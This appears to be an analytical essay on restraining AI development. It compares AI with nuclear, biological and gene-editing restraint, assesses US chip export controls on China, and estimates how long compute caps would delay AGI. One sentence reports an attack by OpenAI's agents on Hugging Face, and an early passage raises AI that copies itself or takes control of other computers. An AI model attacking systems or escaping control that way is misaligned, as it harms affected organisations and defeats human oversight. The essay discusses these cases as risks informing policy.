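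Restraint on gene editing therefore delayed the first edited babies by only a few years. It failed because a small team with ordinary laboratory and clinic equipment could do the work in secret. Restraint recovered afterward, and no wave of imitators followed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries hardly pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make those countries more competitive, and that they hold back without any explicit agreement. But commercial interest may be growing. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos.

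One rogue scientist could not make human gene editing a worldwide practice, and the risk fell mainly on three children, the last of whom was born in 2019. A restriction that fails once and then holds is good enough for a danger of that size. It might be useless against an AI that could copy itself or take control of other computers.

### The cases that people forget

Grace argues that restraint is much more common than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year.

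Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper investigation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were. Anyone who judges restraint by its famous failures will therefore underestimate how often it succeeds.

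The list can also mislead in the other direction, because some of these technologies were bad ideas or bad investments. Maas includes the electric car, which he says lost to petrol in the early twentieth century partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine. The poor range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation. He also includes a ten-year American military programme to develop "machines that think", which the government abandoned in the early 1990s for more practical computing projects. Developers have since returned to that goal with far more money, so the decision at most delayed AI. Maas concedes that it is often hard to tell why people gave up a technology, but he thinks risk, treaty commitments or public pressure did decide a few cases. A list compiled in 1985 would also probably have counted Soviet biological weapons as a success for restraint, because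 the programme was still secret.

The best tests of restraint are technologies that would have been worth a lot of money. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines three: nuclear power, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Disapproval among climate scientists and campaigners has largely prevented research on it.

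AI Impacts itself questions whether the developers of these technologies would have captured much of their value. No company could charge the world for a cooler climate, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everyone. A technology worth trillions to society may therefore earn its developer very little. AI companies, by contrast, sell their product directly to users, and AI Impacts expects them to capture more of its value.

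Norms can also collapse quickly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the first geoengineering proposal to 1974 and the end of the scientific taboo to 2006, 32 years later. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. The taboo depended on a small community that a single respected member could sway. The AI research community is far larger, and many people have already built careers in it.

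### Do chips resemble enriched uranium?

Restraint has lasted longest where a dangerous technology needed something scarce, where outsiders could see violations, where states lost little by giving it up, or where nearly everyone feared or condemned it. The table compares AI with the three main cases on each condition.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human cloning and gene editing | Frontier AI in 2026 |
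|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Strong: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Weak | Weak | Strong for training, weak for running a finished model |
| Visibility | High for tests, moderate for secret plants | Low | Low until someone announces a birth | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
| Value given up | Low, because civilian power stays legal | Low | Low so far | Very high |
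| Shared fear or disapproval | Strong | Strong | Strong | Divided |
| Result so far | Prevention in most states, delay in others | Neither in the Soviet Union, apparent compliance in most other states | Prevention of cloning, delay of gene editing | No international limit |

People who compare chips with enriched uranium are thinking of the bottleneck, since both come from a small number of plants. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, does not use the comparison himself but agrees that the chip supply chain gives anyone who wants to restrain AI considerable leverage. (He works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.)

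Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think non-proliferation was enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb is hard to build without enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because its basic techniques are well known and rivals can match the best systems within months. They consider encryption the better precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

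The two sides are partly talking about different stages. Kapoor and Narayanan worry mostly about misuse by criminals and terrorists, who need only a copy of a finished model, and such a copy is much more like encryption software than like uranium. Carlsmith worries mainly about whoever first trains a system that people cannot control. Training one still takes tens of thousands of chips, so "no physical bottleneck" is too strong in this case. The uranium comparison therefore works fairly well for the first superintelligence, but poorly once a model's files are public.

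Even for training, limiting access to chips is a less reliable control than limiting access to uranium. A uranium bomb needs roughly as much fissile material today as it did decades ago, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability. Inspectors can also judge uranium by its enrichment. Most power stations use fuel enriched to less than 5%, so a stock at 90% is immediately suspicious. But the same chips can train a dangerous agent or a medical model, so an inspector has to find out what they are computing.

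Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI harder to restrain. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries keep the profitable part of nuclear technology, but the AI agents that worry people most are also what AI companies' customers want to buy. More nuclear weapons add little security once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. This weakens Amodei's comparison with Cold War missile treaties, because a country that accepts a cap on AI might give up an advantage that keeps growing.

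Fear of extinction could offset some of these disadvantages. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too, but if your rival is holding back, racing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning is unlikely to be worth that. Each country then wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint can last without either acting against its own interests.

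The example works only if both governments believe something like those numbers. After Hiroshima, nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI's accident risks are more subtle and can sound fantastic, and that AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a visible warning, and it helped change Amodei's mind but did not change President Trump's.

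## What have export controls done to China's AI developers?

The export controls on AI chips that the United States has imposed on China since October 2022 are the largest attempt any country has made to hold back another country's AI. Four years later, Chinese developers still release models only months behind the best American ones, so the controls have not stopped China from developing advanced AI. It is much harder to tell how much they have delayed it, partly because the American government kept changing the rules and often enforced them weakly.

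### Four years of tightening and loosening

The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China the best data-centre chips or the machines for making them, and officials would normally refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then legally sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100 but calculated about as fast. In October 2023, BIS changed the definition to cover them. It also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip for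 China, the H20.

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes another set of rules issued around the change of president. A December 2024 rule extended American controls over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.

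Policy on direct sales to China also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. Exporters had to certify that the American market had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who would use them.

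The January rule set its limit in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. BIS would consider sales of chips below 21,000 TPP. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limit. Within nine months, the United States had gone from blocking the H20 to considering sales of the H200.

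The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again, this time on renting computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China. Running at 30% of full speed, that many H100s would need almost seven months to do the computation DeepSeek-R1 required. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough for modest projects without triggering the rule, but not enough for a frontier training run. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so splitting a large job between connected sites doesn't avoid the limit.

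The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the limits on renting. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until about mid-February 2027, so the rule can have had little of its effect yet.

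### How Chinese developers kept getting computing power

Chinese companies built stockpiles before each rule took effect. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Announcing a control in advance gives buyers time to stockpile. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises an account from three unnamed people that some Chinese companies were asking data centre operators to reserve capacity just before the November rule. A stockpile helps less each year as leading developers move to larger clusters and better chips, but it can keep a laboratory competitive for several years.

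Smugglers also supplied China with controlled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived illegally in 2024. The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of supplying Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

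The law was less clear about chips bought through overseas subsidiaries. After the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies may have acquired Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). BIS (2026) said in guidance at the end of May that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated. Its spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023.

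Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips openly by paying a data centre in another country to run their training, so that no chip had to enter China. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* quotes a warning from October 2023 that the original rules might allow this. BIS took three more years to act. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that BIS was studying the practice in August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot drew attention to the gap by releasing its Kimi K3 model. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

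China can also make its own chips. Huawei designs the best-known ones, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without EUV machines, which lowers its output of usable chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is scarce in China. For a time, Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary. American rules now require chip manufacturers to check who their customers really are.

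Even with all these sources, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much as Chinese companies can use at home and abroad. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with ending H200 licences, would raise that to twelve times. By that estimate, smuggling, renting and licensed H200 sales together supply about half of the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

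### How far behind are Chinese models?

Measures of the lag usually count the time between an American or closed model first reaching a given test score and a Chinese or open-weight model reaching the same score. Most cover open-weight models, the best of which have mostly been Chinese since the end of 2024. Raschka counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the release of the open model's weights. On this count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

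The lag keeps growing between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Two people can therefore quote quite different figures for the same model and both be right, if they measured the lag on different dates.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and averages the lag over time. On yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*'s page, a chart does something close to Raschka's calculation with a different index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, a model can complete half the time. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months, so

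lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the best public American and Chinese models on its own suite of benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open and closed models at release | 64 to 130 days for the three Chinese models above |
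| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Open and closed models, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that open and closed models complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
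| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. yaroslavvb's chart puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it about eight months behind. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes leak into training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and that department has some interest in showing that America is ahead. But *How far behind are open models?* also finds a larger gap on private benchmarks, so a true lag nearer eight months than three seems plausible.

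The trend is even less clear. yaroslavvb's chart shows a lag of 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. R1 came out the next month, a little over four months behind by Raschka's method. No chip policy could have cut the lag that much in four weeks. Unlike V3, R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, as was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Since R1, the lag has moved up and down by a month or two, depending on the measure, with no obvious response to the controls.

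A lag in open-weight models is also an imperfect measure of China's position, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. In a November 2025 evaluation, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also noted a growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier. If one falls behind, another may release a better model.

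### Do Chinese laboratories say they lack chips?

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less training compute. Neither statement proves that the controls caused DeepSeek's chip shortage, since almost every AI company wants more chips, but DeepSeek's admission of a weakness that it attributes to limited compute is fairly good evidence.

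In July 2026 Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, a much larger successor to Kimi K3. The company was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips to train it (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) then reported, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

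If each major Moonshot release is two months behind on the day it appears and the next comes six months later, the lag rises from two months to eight between releases and averages five. With a year between releases, it rises to fourteen months and averages eight, an increase of three months in the average. The increase would be larger if a shortage of chips also made each new model weaker. In practice, smaller updates such as K3.1 and models from other Chinese companies would fill part of the gap between major releases.

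Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already fallen behind schedule. According to The Business Times, it had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said the new limits on renting could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says can match models three or four times as large. If so, better design is making up for some of the missing computing power.

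### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives Chinese developers another way to make up for scarce chips. A developer pays for each answer once and can train on it repeatedly. But the developer still needs a good base model of its own, which takes a lot of computing power to train, and the distilled model can't do everything the stronger model can.

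AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

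On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already defended the practice at talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises. Distillation is common and legal in itself. The dispute is over how some companies get the model answers they train on, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

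The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official said that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. One of the people quoted by The Business Times blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which is some evidence that it matters. If that account is right, withdrawing American models would slow at least one leading Chinese developer. But Z.AI lost some of its access to American models' answers at about the same time as the new chip rule threatened its computing, so its release date won't show which did more harm.

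### Restricting models instead of chips

Governments can also apply export controls to finished models. In 2026, such controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A chip ban mainly affects what a rival can train a year or two later, but suspending a model has immediate effects. Customers lose a tool they were using, rivals can no longer collect the model's answers for distillation, and the developer loses sales. Those lost sales make a long suspension expensive for the country that imposes it.

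Raschka's figures suggest that a rival can offer a substitute within months. Fable 5 set a new high score in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, scores higher on the same index. Even a complete and permanent ban on Fable 5 would therefore have kept that level of general capability from foreign users for only about five months, unless the ban also slowed Moonshot down.

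The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS began to withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. The November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights and added the limits on rented chips. A control on weights would make theft and transfer abroad easier to punish, but it would not stop distillation, which requires only that foreign customers can send questions to a model on an American server.

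### What would China have done without the controls?

Measuring the effect of export controls requires knowing how advanced Chinese AI companies would be with free access to American chips, which nobody can observe. Suppose they are now four months behind American companies. If they would have drawn level without the controls, the controls have set them back four months. If they would have been two months ahead, the controls have set them back six. If they would have been four months behind anyway, the controls have not slowed them.

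Comparing dates does not help much either. Nvidia sold China the H800 legally until late 2023, and chips stay useful for years. The US government then relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips overseas until November. The past four years are therefore weak evidence that strict controls don't work, because the United States has hardly tried them.

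The case that export controls preserved America's lead is strong for computing power but weaker for capability. People who make it can point to the sixfold gap in computing power and to what DeepSeek has written about its own models. Chinese companies have also gone to some trouble to get Nvidia chips, including paying smugglers, which suggests that they can't easily do without them. But these companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips. Amazon, which has no trouble buying chips, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026, and Raschka finds it about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into an open model than Moonshot did, but access to chips isn't enough to put a company ahead.

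The opposing view is that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and that selling it chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia also stood to earn a great deal from those sales. China had wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls and had set up a national investment fund for it in 2014, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing has also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips by discouraging purchases of American ones, even when Washington permitted the sales.

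Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 give the ratio of American computing power to the total that Chinese companies can use.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| United States lets China rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| United States enforces strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

At either rate of growth in Chinese production, strict controls leave America further ahead. But if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the fair comparison is between the top left and the bottom right of the table, and the ratio is 5 to 1 in both. The disagreement is therefore about how much faster Chinese factories expand because of the controls. The limits on chipmaking machines also matter, because they slow the factories that a ban on chips encourages. Few people on either side claim that China would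 stop making its own chips if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would need to know how many usable AI chips Chinese factories make each year, how much memory is available for those chips, and how many foreign chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent. They would also need to know the training compute of the main Chinese models, which developers increasingly keep secret. Sales of the H200 could also help. If Chinese companies were free to buy it and still chose Huawei's chips, the domestic industry would no longer depend on American controls to find customers.

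The November rule may provide the best test so far, because it affects companies that rent chips abroad much more than those that rely on chips in China. If Moonshot's releases slow over the next year while companies with their own domestic supply keep to their schedules, the lost computing power is the most likely cause.

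## How much time would limits on computing power buy?

Export controls slow some developers while others keep buying chips. If a compute cap covered everyone, no unrestricted developer could pull ahead, but AI would still improve because researchers would keep finding better ways to use the chips they had. The length of the delay would depend mainly on how fast methods improve and whether improving them requires more chips.

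### A worked example

Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and methods become 3× as efficient each year, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12×. Suppose also that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how far away AGI is on this scale. Without a cap, the time to AGI is

log(1,000) / (log 4 + log 3) ≈ 2.8 years

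If a cap freezes training compute, the log 4 term drops out and AGI takes 6.3 years, three and a half years longer than without the cap. If the chip shortage also halves the rate of algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, AGI takes 12.6 years.

Automated research could remove most of this delay. Suppose AI models do so much of the work that the rate of algorithmic progress, again measured in orders of magnitude, triples, so that methods improve 27× a year. AGI would then arrive in 2.1 years even with training compute frozen, which is earlier than in the original case with no cap. With the same fast research and growing compute, it would arrive in 1.5 years, so the freeze would still delay AGI, but only by about seven months.

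Fourfold annual growth in compute is close to recent rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate of 4.1× a year for the training budgets of notable models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. That pace may not last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that bigger projects will take longer and that investors will increase spending in smaller steps. If compute grew only 2× a year without a cap, AGI in the example would be 3.9 years away, and a freeze would delay it by 2.4 years.

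### How fast do methods improve?

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. They based this on a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho raised his guess to around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, the new figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

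Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show long trends. A popular approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With few data points, the line can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated naively, that means methods become more than 200 million times (5^12) more efficient each year. Ho's own 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and he concedes that this could have badly distorted its estimate.

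MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws such lines for many capability levels and takes a weighted average of the slopes. Its estimate of 60× per year is near the top of the plausible range, and Epoch AI's list of estimates gives a median of only 16× from MIRI's work. The paper measures progress in matching existing models. Costs may fall faster for followers than for whoever is trying to reach a new level first, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the existing model itself.

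Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the eight-month halving time and Amodei's guess of 4× a year. The close agreement between the three figures is less reassuring than it looks, because one describes the cost of running models and another the cost of training them. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6× a year when he holds training data and model size fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which he also worked on, estimates 2.1× a year from experiments.

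The table puts these rates into the worked example. Compute still grows 4× a year without a cap, and AGI is still 1,000× away.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to AGI without a cap | Time with compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 3.7 years | 14.7 years | 11 years |
| 2.1× (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 3.2 years | 9.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 3× (the worked example) | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
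| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |

Estimates of the delay from the same policy range from five months to eleven years, and any single figure mostly reflects an assumption about how fast algorithms will improve.

### Do better methods need more chips?

The table assumes that methods go on improving at the old rate after compute stops growing. There is some evidence that they would not.

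*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines where the enormous efficiency gains since 2012 came from. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to a newer network design, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the best network design of the early 2010s. The 2024 estimate for the same period was a factor of 22,000.

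The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The advantage of the newer one, the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, grew with the scale of training. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If this trend continued up to the scale of training in 2023, the first Transformers would already be about 350 times as efficient as LSTMs there. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. By this account, two changes that help mainly in large training runs produced 88% of the efficiency gains, measured in orders of magnitude. For a developer limited to runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods would have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

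If that is right, a freeze on compute would also slow progress in methods. Developers would no longer get growing returns from their existing methods, and they would find it harder to recognise the next Transformer, because such an idea can look unremarkable in a small test. But the largest runs in the study used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating a trend by four or five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic.

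The study also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress credited to algorithms. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on it. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute. Ho also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. A cap on training runs alone would leave work on data largely unaffected, but a cap on all research computing would limit some of it, because generating data also takes chips.

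*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the original papers to calculate how much compute was needed to develop each of 36 algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter needed almost none. If regulators had limited every researcher to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s, about half of the 36 would still have been possible, including the Transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of full speed could perform in less than two days.

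Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his method probably understates the compute that researchers need, because papers seldom report failed experiments and he could not include the leading companies' closed models. The method also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. For improvements whose experiments use a significant amount of compute, the amount required is rising by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a tight cap would then rule out much more than it would now.

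Barnett's finding is compatible with Gundlach's because inventing a method can take much less computing power than benefiting fully from it. A researcher with eight chips could have invented the Transformer but would have gained much less from it than a company with thousands. So a cap would leave researchers with plenty of ideas, but it would make it harder to tell which ones work at scale and shrink the gains from those that do. Halving algorithmic progress, as in the 12.6-year case, is a reasonable guess at the combined effect, but nobody has measured it.

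### What changes when AI does the research

A capped developer can also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026, using eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The standard for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the experimental compute counted as twice as good. Frontier models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

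At that rate, better choices would make up for a 90% cut in experimental compute in about ten months. The trend is unlikely to continue for years, because only a large experiment can settle some questions. *TasteVal* also gives models a problem to work on, so it does not test whether they can pick one worth solving. Better judgment therefore weakens a cap, but a capped developer would still be slower than an uncapped one, which would gain the same skill and keep its chips.

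Automation also makes research more dependent on chips. If the speed of research rises with the square root of experimental compute and the square root of labour, cutting compute to a fifth slows human researchers by √5, or about 2.2 times. If the researchers are AI models, the same cut also leaves fewer of them. Losing parallel workers does less harm than slowing each one down, so effective labour might rise only with the square root of their number. Research would then be 5^0.75, or about 3.3, times slower. The exponents are rough guesses, but a cap on all research computing would plausibly slow an automated laboratory by a larger factor than one staffed by people. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on a related limit. Even millions of AI researchers have to divide up their work and combine the results, which may hold them back however capable each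 one is.

The case that worries people most is a software intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement speeds up without any new chips. Economists' condition for this is that the returns to research exceed 1, meaning that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of the methods. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that many of them are based on methods improving 3× a year, and that using his figure of 10× would raise them several-fold. But they also include gains that came from growing compute rather than research, which makes them too high. He leans towards thinking that compute would be a strong bottleneck, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. At that pace, developers in the worked example would reach AGI in about seven months with a fixed stock of chips.

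### When compute is the bottleneck

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which research cannot outrun compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability. Call it Y, and let C be training compute, A the efficiency of the methods and X the compute that goes into experiments. Then

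Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues deduce that their growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

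Part of the forecasting model was tested on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in close to a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast is that AI able to do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI able to do it 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. More demanding milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The dates are probably too late, since the forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months and the best closed models have recently improved faster than that, so the relative sizes of the delays are more useful.

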